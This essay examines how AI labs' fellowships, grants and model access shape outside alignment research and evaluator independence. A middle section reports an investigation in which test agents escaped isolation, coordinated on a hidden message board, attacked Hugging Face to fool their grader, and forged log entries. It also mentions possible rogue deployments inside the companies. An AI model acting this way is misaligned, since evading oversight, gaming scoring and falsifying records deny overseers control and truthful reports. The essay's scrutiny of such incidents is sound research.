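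One MATS participant said they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job. Another said that without MATS they likely wouldn't have gone into technical research, and that they weren't sure the change was for the better.

People are poor judges of what would have happened without help. Fellows may give a programme too much credit because they enjoyed it and feel grateful, or underestimate how much they needed it because they did well. They also can't know what the next applicant in line would have done with their place. MATS acknowledges much of this. It described a later survey, with 123 respondents in 2025, as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggested treating the results as an upper bound on its impact. Kidd has also said that an independent analysis would obviously be preferable to an internal one.

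The 2025 survey is more useful for explaining how a fellowship helps. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV or a good reference may only help one capable candidate get a job ahead of another. A reference still has some value for the field if it helps employers choose better people, and a few months of supervised research is a much better test than an interview. This benefit is probably greater at Anthropic, which watches its fellows work before it decides whom to hire.

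Before the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found from surveys that the average alumnus would have taken part for $13.50 an hour, and about a third for nothing. It cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and had room for about 18 more scholars. Anthropic's stipend works out at about $96 an hour. A lower rate would pay for more fellows, but only if there were enough mentors. It might also put off the mid-career professionals the programme was created for, who have families and mortgages and could earn a good salary elsewhere. They are among the people most likely to be new to the field.

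### Do labs drain outside groups?

In a LessWrong discussion of which organisations had absorbed the field's experienced people, METR founder Beth Barnes listed 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years in technical safety work. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of them and thought there might be as many again whom she was less sure about. By contrast, she said METR tried not to take people away from other good work and had hired only two or three of its technical staff from full-time safety research. Another participant agreed and called Anthropic's effect on the supply of safety researchers "massive".

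Barnes's list supports a narrower complaint. She classed 21 of the 30 as coming from safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and only nine as coming from universities and non-profits. Most of the people she named had therefore moved from one lab to another, which doesn't directly take anyone away from outside research. Outside groups also compete with each other for staff. A critic in the same discussion named 14 people at METR who had been around AI safety for years and would probably have been working on something related if METR didn't exist.

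Losing nine experienced researchers would still hurt a field of a few hundred people, but the field has regained some of their time. Five of the nine (Sam Bowman, Samuel Marks, Fabien Roger, Ethan Perez and Collin Burns) were among the possible mentors in Anthropic's January posting. They now help train people, most of whom don't go on to join Anthropic. But their former universities and non-profits have lost their research, and the fellows they train work on Anthropic's priorities.

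Universities may have more to lose than non-profits. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 study that used data from nearly seven million papers. It found that a very highly cited researcher about five years into her career was 100 times as likely to leave for a company within the next year as a ten-year veteran with average citations. The study covered AI in general, and the ratio doesn't show how many people left. It does suggest that companies hire many of the young researchers who would otherwise have led university groups and might have offered independent criticism. One alum in MATS's 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, expecting to contribute to alignment directly, learn how research works at a leading lab and save some money.

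Such moves matter less if researchers can do good work without a lab. Kidd thinks that people can do excellent interpretability work on models somewhat behind the frontier. He is less sure about work on how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones, which needs more capable models as they appear. A researcher who studies that kind of supervision may achieve more inside a lab, so her move can be good for alignment even when it is bad for the group she leaves.

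Defenders of lab experience can cite researchers who left labs to start outside organisations. Christiano left OpenAI to found ARC, and thought his years there had made him better at connecting theory with real systems. Barnes, who founded METR, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI in 2019, and METR now has deeper access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator. If working at OpenAI helped either of them build an organisation, the benefit to outside research could outweigh the loss of several ordinary researchers to labs. Labs also help in smaller ways, such as mentoring. In MATS's 2024 survey, the mentors who gave alumni the most value had plenty of experience and time, and several were safety researchers at labs.

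But founders don't have to come from labs. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research and says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His account is stronger evidence than most survey answers because he is describing one decision he knows well.

Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for how many of its fellows became founders. The first cohort began only in March 2025, so it would be too early to expect many founders. Christiano and Barnes are also imperfect guides to what the fellows will do, because both were employees who had worked on the labs' own models, while a fellow spends four months working mostly on models that anyone can use.

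## Does support change what researchers study or say?

Fellows at a lab work on questions that fit the lab's priorities, and evaluators inside a lab see only what the company agrees to show them. If such arrangements lead researchers to ask worse questions or keep quiet about what they find, the supported work is worth less than its volume suggests, which means a lower Q in the formula for D.

The support can still do some good in that case. Suppose a researcher would do work worth 5 units without a lab's support, and 8 with the lab's money and a free choice of topic. But the lab pays only for topics on its list, and her work on those is worth 6. Ignoring costs and freed money, the lab adds 1 unit where it could have added 3. If her work on the listed topics were worth only 4, the support would do harm, even though she would have more money and might publish more papers.

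The formula also leaves out people the lab never supports. Someone who hopes for a fellowship next year may avoid criticising the company now, and the loss of anything useful she would otherwise have written should count against the programme.

Labs can influence outside researchers in four main ways, and the terms of the support make each of them stronger or weaker.

| Route of influence | Terms that strengthen it | Terms that limit it |
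|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Lists of priorities, project ideas from the lab's mentors, usage rules | Selection by a third party, money without a fixed topic |
| Control over publication | Confidentiality clauses, review before publication, a right to redact | A guaranteed right to publish, a public statement about redactions |
| Self-censorship | Short grants that the lab may renew, the prospect of a job | Long grants, other funders, anonymous channels |
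| Withdrawal of support | Access that the lab can end whenever it likes | Notice periods, models that researchers can download and keep |

Nobody seems to have measured these effects directly for alignment research, for instance by comparing what lab-supported and other outside researchers study and conclude. The best evidence comes from other fields and from a few evaluators who have described their own dealings with labs.

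### Choice of topics

Labs are fairly open about choosing topics, as Anthropic is with its credits and fellowships. Usage rules have a less obvious effect. A researcher who could lose her account for breaking them may avoid studying jailbreaks. The Alignment Project limits labs' influence over topics because UK AISI chooses the projects.

Labs' own research may indicate which topics they might steer outside researchers toward. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies with 795 from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical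 and financial uses, or copyright, so commercial interests are probably not the main reason these topics are neglected.

If labs steer outsiders in the same direction, they draw researchers towards alignment. A count of alignment papers would then show a gain, even if some of them had given up equally valuable work on how chatbots affect users. Within alignment, a lab might favour research that improves its current models over research on whether its whole approach will fail. Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, not sponsored outsiders with unsponsored ones, so their figures can't show whether either shift has happened.

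Social media research is a closer comparison, because it also depends on companies for data and access. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had a tie recent enough for the journal to expect disclosure, but only 20% disclosed any tie.

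Ties were unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation and rare in papers about how the platforms work. This fits the worry that companies draw attention to their users' choices and away from the design of their products. It doesn't prove that they do, since companies may support people who already prefer to study how misinformation is shared. The definition of a tie is also broad. It covers a scientist who once wrote a paper with a Google employee, even if the paper had nothing to do with social media. By that standard, most prominent alignment researchers outside the labs would probably have ties too, including many whose opinions no lab has changed.

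The support was also concentrated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each company had funded or collaborated with each author, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Deep access to AI labs is similarly concentrated in a few organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood. If a lab influenced the choices of even two or three of them, it could affect much of what the field knows about unreleased models.

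A sponsor's preferences can also spread to researchers who never took its money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of about 49,800 AI papers, found that researchers increasingly prefer to cite work funded by large technology companies, while the funded papers cite less and less work from outside their own group. The study did not measure quality. The funded papers may get more attention because they had better data and more computing, but a student looking for a promising subject will still come across the sponsors' questions first.

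### Control over publication

A sponsor's contracts can affect what becomes public. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when American university researchers lost government money and some of them turned to companies. They used grant records from 22 universities for 2001 to 2017, with about 18,000 people in the main analysis. They compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the cuts probably caused the later differences.

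The affected researchers published about 15% less, and the lost papers tended to be the more basic and more cited ones. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of the average rate, but their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled. Their total funding fell by 14%, while private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any.

The fall in publications is about the same size as the fall in funding, so the loss of money could explain all of it, but it can't easily explain the rise in patents. Babina and colleagues think the source of the money mattered because companies' contracts gave the companies broad rights over the results, while federal grants usually came with no such contract. Of the patents that went to companies, over 40% went to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% if the matches had been random. *The Color of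 Money*, an earlier version of the study, also linked a larger share of private funding to researchers being more likely to join an established company and less likely to stay in academia.

These results carry over to alignment only in part. A lab's grant usually adds to public money instead of replacing it, and government funding for alignment has been rising, so the opposite of the American experiment is happening. Patents also matter little in alignment, and the more likely loss is that a lab keeps a useful method or an awkward result to itself. Still, the study suggests that a company grant is not dangerous in itself, and that much depends on the rights the company gets in return. A grant from OpenAI that passes through UK AISI is very different from a contract that lets OpenAI approve the paper.

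Labs used to have nearly complete control over what evaluators could publish about their unreleased models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found. The terms have since improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none of them could veto the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these hard to shut down.

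The companies could also redact information that wasn't public, and METR noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the exercise without any announcement. Such an exit can distort the overall picture even if every published sentence is true. For example, if ten companies take part, three have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw, readers see problems at one company in eight (12.5%) instead of three in ten (30%).

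Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such terms are rarely public. Labs usually write a separate contract for each outside assessor and can affect the timing, scope and publication of the work. This makes it hard to compare arrangements, or to tell whether an evaluator who published nothing had found nothing.

### Self-censorship

Researchers may soften their conclusions even when no contract requires it. Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug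 on each measure, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would find that it worked, and 67 would reach a favourable overall conclusion.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who got the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so someone who checked only a sponsored study's methods could miss the problem. Part of the difference could arise before a study begins, since a company has reason to pay for trials it expects to succeed.

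Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. It included only four papers on harms, and their combined result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. This limits the comparison with AI safety, where harms usually matter most.

The review is most relevant to outsiders who test a lab's own model or safeguards. It is much less relevant to a mathematician with a grant from The Alignment Project, because a theorem seldom makes OpenAI look good or bad. A sponsor's preferred results are also harder to identify in AI than in medicine. A drug company gains little from a trial in which its drug fails. A finding that a lab's model deceives people causes the lab some embarrassment, but it also suggests that the model is powerful and that the lab takes safety seriously. Anthropic, for example, has publicised blackmail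 by its own models. A lab has a clearer interest in hearing that its safeguards work, so I expect the kind of bias found in medical research to appear first in tests of safeguards.

METR has given a rare first-hand account of an AI evaluator holding back. It wrote in its risk report that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

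A careful editor might have cut the weak claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because a government deciding which lab to inspect first would want to know which one is worst. METR deserves credit for telling its readers about these choices, even though it would look more independent if it had kept quiet about them.

The effect of such pressure should depend on how important a finding is. If future access is worth V to a researcher, and publishing raises the chance of losing it by p, then her expected loss from publishing is p × V. If V is 20 units and p is 10%, that loss is 2 units, so she would still publish a finding worth 10 but would drop one worth 1. Dramatic discoveries would therefore appear much as they would have without the pressure. Minor criticisms would disappear, and a hundred such omissions could hide a pattern even though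 nobody would notice any single one.

The pressure to avoid criticizing the labs is probably strongest for people at the start of their careers. A fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason not to use a four-month fellowship to show that the company's methods don't work, while a tenured professor has less to lose. Nobody appears to have checked whether fellows' papers are less critical of the labs than professors' papers.

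### Withdrawn support

Labs have sometimes ended support with little warning. In March 2023 OpenAI told users it would retire Codex, its family of code-writing models, within days. Researchers had used Codex in many published papers. After they complained, OpenAI kept the models available through its researcher access programme.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. An outside researcher who had already received her Superalignment grant money could still finish her project, but many of the people at OpenAI most likely to use her results had left or moved to other work.

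Neither case shows a lab punishing a researcher for her findings. OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex affected the company's critics and admirers equally. Such withdrawals make supported research less reliable, and a sensible researcher allows for them by choosing models she can download. They don't give her a reason to keep quiet, because silence wouldn't protect her from losing access.

The threat of losing support can influence researchers even if no lab ever withdraws it. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, argued that the report wasn't independent in any sense. The commenter said that if OpenAI disliked the result, it could refuse access next time, stop supplying free use of its models, or not invite the investigators back.

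### The Hugging Face investigation

That report is the best available test of whether supported outsiders publish unwelcome findings. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigate part of the incident. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices.

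*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported results that were embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program that would score their work. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. About 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was already selling. Some agents also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 of the records the investigators studied contained such false entries.

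But OpenAI had considerable control over the investigation. It set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

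The agreement excluded other questions from METR's list. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour had arisen in training and what might correct it. Alignment researchers would probably have learned most from the question about training. The investigators also could not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned improvements. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. Its comments also led the investigators to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

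The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and made it unavailable even to its own researchers. To get through the records in time, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it often accepted the attacking agents' view of events and may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was. Free use of OpenAI's model saved the investigators a great deal of work, but much of their evidence therefore came through an OpenAI product.

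Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, lists unanswered questions, including why OpenAI did not stop the test when it discovered the message board and why it failed to keep about 10% of the agents' logs. He also cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

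Some evidence counts against the suspicion of a cover-up. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when the investigators found gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 full records of what agents had done and thought, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Greenblatt also felt free to write afterwards that AI analysis of the records was often wrong or missed key details. As Kahn points out, this casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to use AI models to monitor other models.

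The investigation therefore shows that outsiders who depend on a lab for access will publish serious findings about it, but it is weaker evidence that they will publish ordinary ones. People already knew about the attack, so a mild report would have damaged METR's and Redwood's reputations. An evaluator who finds a modest fault in a model that nobody is discussing has less to gain from publishing it and just as much access to lose. The terms also limited this report more than any visible timidity did, which suggests that better terms would help more than braver evaluators.

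### Refusing payment

To protect its independence, METR refuses money from AI companies and donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it couldn't remove. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and public bodies, some of which may depend on AI wealth.

The policy prevents a lab from threatening METR's salaries, but it has a drawback, because METR has to compete with the labs for staff who understand the latest safety research, as Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. The policy also allows what METR calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. METR uses these for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would hamper its work.

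A charity could have paid for the computing in the Hugging Face investigation, but it could not have supplied the agents' records or the nine researchers. Researchers who refuse a lab's money therefore still depend on the lab for access, which is harder to replace than funding. METR took no money from the companies but still held back on unflattering claims in its risk report.

### Disclosure and legal protection

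Disclosure would help readers allow for a sponsor's influence, but voluntary disclosure works badly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent industry ties in 42% of the 227 social media papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests. They also compared journal editors' CVs with public records, which included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Industry funding may therefore be much more extensive than the published figures suggest.

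Brundage and colleagues would require anyone who audits a frontier lab to disclose financial ties. They also propose standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors in either direction. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. They know the current system well, and their employers might gain from a larger market for audits.

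The field is small, and many of the people who understand frontier models, including METR's founder, learned about them at a lab. A strict waiting period would keep some of the best candidates out of auditing for a year or more, and might lead others to stay at the labs. A rule that covered only audits of a person's former employer would do less damage.

The paper's main legal proposal is a targeted safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research and auditing from legal consequences, provided that auditors followed established good practice. The contributors want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Such a rule could help the jailbreak researcher who now risks losing her account, if developers also adopted it and promised not to close accounts over legitimate research.

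A safe harbour can protect people from punishment, but a lab can still decline to renew a grant, offer a fellow a job or invite an evaluator back without breaking any rule or giving a reason. Kahn therefore argues for a regulator that could investigate incidents and force companies to hand over evidence. Such a regulator would not need OpenAI's goodwill. It would help most with incidents and risk assessments, but would do little for alignment researchers who want to work with a lab on a new training method, since they need willing colleagues as well as documents.

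### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since begun, though OpenAI's agreements give evaluators less access than METR has at Anthropic.

Embedding evaluators makes it harder for a company to hide a problem by choosing what to send them. Evaluators who can search internal systems don't have to rely on a selection of records, as the Hugging Face investigators did at first. But embedding also makes evaluators more dependent on the company, because they have more access to lose and see more that they can't discuss. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on labs using non-public information. This rule is reasonable, since no company would admit people who disclose its secrets, but the outsiders who know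 most about Anthropic may have to stay silent in public debates about the company unless a formal report covers the point.

Evaluators also need employees to speak openly, but employees have reasons to be cautious. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that staff may worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements, or about creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. It recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews and clear instructions about what staff should share. OpenAI's reported right to choose which employees Apollo may speak to would make such interviews less useful, because OpenAI has most reason to leave out the employees who are likely to criticise it.

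The companies' pledges are voluntary, so evaluators are still in the weaker position. A reader of METR's risk report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be less true now that labs have made public promises, because a lab that expelled METR would have to explain why. It would face less pressure if it narrowed METR's access gradually or let an agreement expire. Embedded evaluators would have more leverage if their contracts let them publish their conclusions without approval and announce when a company had cut their access.

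## How could the difference be estimated in practice?

Labs and funders hold most of the records needed to estimate what their support adds, but hardly any have used them for this. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 training programmes, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. At least $70 million has gone into such programmes, but none of the 17 had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that mentioned what participants would otherwise have done relied on the participants' own answers. Thomas-Walters acknowledges that the programmes are small and fast, and that few of their staff have any training in evaluation.

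### Applicants near a cut-off

Jacob and Lefgren's study of NIH grants compared applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. Thomas-Walters recommends the same method for safety fellowships and suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Public profiles usually show this, so nobody has to answer a survey.

The method works best when selectors can't tell apart the applicants near the cutoff, and some evidence suggests they can't. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

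Another comparison is possible when a funder's budget changes. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a small charitable fund that paid for early-stage work on AI safety and other long-term risks. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that its managers scored proposals from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and then 2.5, and a shortage of donations had raised it to 2.9 by August 2023. A proposal that scored 2.3 would have received money in October 2022 but not in January 2023. Researchers could compare proposals with the same score from before and after November 2022, although ChatGPT came out that month and applicants' other options may have changed too.

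A cut-off study is unreliable if the funder overrides its own scores. Even a good one reveals little about the best projects, and it does not measure what other funders do with the money a grant frees. For OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project, the focus on projects near the cut-off is an advantage, because those are the projects its money paid for.

### What The Alignment Project could show

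UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so it refused 41. Suppose a researcher checks in 2027 which applicants carried out the projects they had proposed, and finds that about half of them did. With n₁ funded and n₂ refused applicants, the smallest difference between the groups that she could reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The 2.8 gives her an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

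| Comparison | Funded | Refused | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortlisted proposals | 60 | 41 | 28 percentage points |
| The 20 nearest the cut-off on each side | 20 | 20 | 44 percentage points |
| The 12 nearest the cut-off on each side | 12 | 12 | 57 percentage points |

If grants raised the share of applicants who went ahead from 40% to 70%, which would be a very large effect, she would probably see it in the full sample and miss it in the other two. But the full sample compares the best proposals with the worst, so she couldn't be sure the grants caused the difference.

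Counting papers would be even less informative. If applicants published an average of ten papers each over the period, with a standard deviation of eight, she would need about 2,000 applicants on each side to detect the 7% increase that Jacob and Lefgren found.

The share of the work that would have existed without the grant is easier to estimate. In the formula for D, this share is a·f + (1 − a)·g. The later work of the refused applicants is direct evidence of it. If 20 of the 41 went ahead anyway, the estimate would be 49%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. She would have to adjust it for projects that were late or smaller than planned, and for the lower quality of the proposals at the bottom of the list.

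UK AISI's procedure would complicate any study comparing funded and refused applicants. After expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, a moderation board considered them too, and it may not have followed the reviewers' ranking. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, all shortlisted applicants would also spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. Those who were refused therefore got help as well, so the comparison would measure the effect of the money but not of the advice. UK AISI later put the number of funded projects at "over 60", so some refused applicants may have received money after the first announcement.

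The timetable could make the study more useful. UK AISI aimed to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. If UK AISI kept to its dates and did not yet know about OpenAI's grant, its records may show which projects it added after learning of the grant. UK AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so a larger sample would have to come from other funds. Thomas-Walters also suggests pooling data from several programmes to get a larger sample.

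### Asking applicants in advance

A funder can ask applicants how likely they are to carry out the project without its grant, and who else might pay for it. It can then check how many of the applicants it rejects go ahead anyway. If they gave themselves a 30% chance on average but 45% went ahead, they underestimated their chances, and the funder could raise the funded applicants' estimates by a similar amount. MATS asked its scholars a similar question, but only after accepting them, so it could not check their answers.

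Applicants have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the money, so the funder should hide their answers from reviewers until decisions are final, and tell applicants that it will. The correction may still be wrong if funded applicants misjudge their prospects differently from refused ones, for example because stronger candidates have more offers they don't yet know about.

The funder should also check on refused applicants more than once. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, warns that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. A refused applicant who is still looking for money after three months may leave the field before another funder is ready.

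### Changes in access

Researchers could also compare people's output before and after a lab gives or withdraws access. They would need the exact dates of the change and a comparison group whose access stayed the same. Suppose a group that loses access to a model goes from ten papers a year to six, while a similar group that uses open models goes from ten to nine. The estimated loss is then three papers a year, since the first group would probably have published one fewer anyway.

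Withdrawals of access for commercial reasons are better evidence than new access, because labs tend to give access to people who are about to do good work. Greenblatt had almost finished his project when Anthropic took him on, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count a mostly finished paper as a result of Anthropic's support. OpenAI's plan to retire Codex in 2023 could have been a good test if the company had not kept the models available to researchers. So few people have had deep access to a lab's models that one unusually productive person could decide the result.

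API credits would be much easier to study. If Anthropic has more good applicants than credits, it could choose among them by lottery. With about 400 winners and 400 losers, it could detect a difference of ten percentage points in the share who complete their experiment. The winners' credits would cost $400,000 at the usual $1,000 each, but Anthropic would presumably have given those credits to other applicants anyway. Its program gets enough applications to fill such a study quickly.

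Lotteries are harder to defend for fellowships. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that time is short, and that choosing even slightly worse fellows could do serious damage, particularly for the best mentors. His objection is much weaker for credits, which don't take up mentors' time.

### Coding published papers

In a larger version of Bucknall and Trager's survey of safety papers, two people could independently record each paper's likely costs, who paid, and whether an open model would have been good enough. Lab support would count as easy to replace for a paper that needed $800 of prompts to a public model, but not for one that retrained an unreleased model.

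This method needs no cooperation from labs, but what researchers used is a poor guide to what they needed. Someone with free Claude credits will use Claude even if an open model would have worked as well. The coders would have to ask the authors, who might not know. Papers also don't always name their sponsors, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research. Projects that researchers gave up for lack of access produce no papers to code.

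### Expert judgement and grantmakers' methods

When there is no data, people who know a case can estimate each input separately. In a structured version, they first write down their figures and reasons alone, then read one another's anonymous reasons and revise. They also predict something checkable, such as which refused applicants will go ahead with their projects anyway, for the organisers, who can then give more weight to the better forecasters. The main difficulty with this method in alignment is that many of the best-informed people have worked for a lab, depend on one for access, or are friends with the researcher.

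Grantmakers mostly rely on looser judgement. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and gave it a score, and other managers could add theirs. A single score combines the value of the project with the chance that it would happen anyway, so an outsider can't separate the two. In a 2023 discussion, a representative of the fund guessed that managers made explicit rough calculations for only 5% to 20% of its grants. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for another charitable fund, lists the "counterfactual likelihood of funding" among the things donors no longer have to investigate themselves, but doesn't explain how Longview's grantmakers estimate it.

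The Long-Term Future Fund listed fictional but representative grants that it would make with different budgets. With $1 million for six months, it might have paid $120,000 for a researcher to develop a new approach to interpretability. With $10 million, it might also have paid for a student to present an alignment paper that the fund's managers didn't think was very important. Such a list helps to estimate m, because when a lab's support frees up a funder's money, the funder will spend it on the next projects on its list.

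According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has never released them. Its staff can misjudge a project at the start. Berger writes that some of Coefficient Giving's early grants that later had a large impact, including those to MATS, did not look especially promising when it made them.

A new platform for sharing the cost of grants could produce better evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026) announces that the fund is closing, partly because many other funders now make similar grants. Most of its remaining money will go through the platform, Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, funders choose which evaluators to trust, and an algorithm splits the cost when several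 funders want the same project. Anyone with the rankings and budgets could rerun the algorithm without one of the funders and see which projects would lose funding. No AI lab is among the participants named so far. If one joined, rerunning the algorithm without it would give a far better estimate of a than a grantmaker's guess, provided that the other funders would have kept the same budgets without the lab.

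### What the AI Safety Index counts

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies using evidence on 37 indicators. One indicator is support for outside safety research, which the institute divides into mentoring, funding and deep access to models. The grading sheet lists what the institute found for each company up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic's entry includes its fellowship, mentors at MATS and API credits, and OpenAI's includes the $7.5 million for The Alignment Project. The institute found no support from xAI. It counted the open-weight models of Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai as a form of deep access, and noted that DeepSeek also releases copies of its models from different stages of training.

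The list is useful as a directory, but it has gaps. OpenAI's entry leaves out the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which the company had announced in April. Google DeepMind's entry includes a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, which would make it larger than OpenAI's grant, but the institute took this from a third-party grants directory, not from Google DeepMind.

The experts graded "existential safety" as a whole. Outside research is one of its four indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give it. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Alibaba Cloud's F therefore doesn't show that it does little for outside researchers, and the institute calls the company's Qwen models one of the world's most widely used open-weight families.

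Even a better list would not measure what the support adds, because it would record only what companies offer. Suppose one lab runs three fellowships for people who all have other good offers in safety research, while another gives a single team access to an unreleased model. The first lab would have more entries, but the second might add more research. The institute set out to judge how responsibly companies behave, and offering support is reasonable evidence of that. But a company that wanted a better grade would have more reason to start another programme than to find out whether its existing ones work.

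### Estimating the value of Christiano's employment

Until someone collects better data, the formula for D can at least show which guesses affect the result most. The estimates below vary one input at a time and hold the others at their middle values.

Let the middle estimate of the value of Christiano's work at OpenAI be 100 units. In the baseline, OpenAI did not employ him and other labs carried on as before. With every input at its middle value, D is 34.

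| Input | Low, middle, high | D at low and high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, value of his work at OpenAI | −100, 100, 200 | −36, 69 | Guess, since people disagree about whether RLHF did good |
| a, chance of another employer or funder | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 42, 30 | Evidence from his earlier grant and his ties to DeepMind |
| f, fraction produced with a replacement | 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 | 61, −11 | Partly evidence, since he could do theory anywhere but could not retrain GPT-3 |
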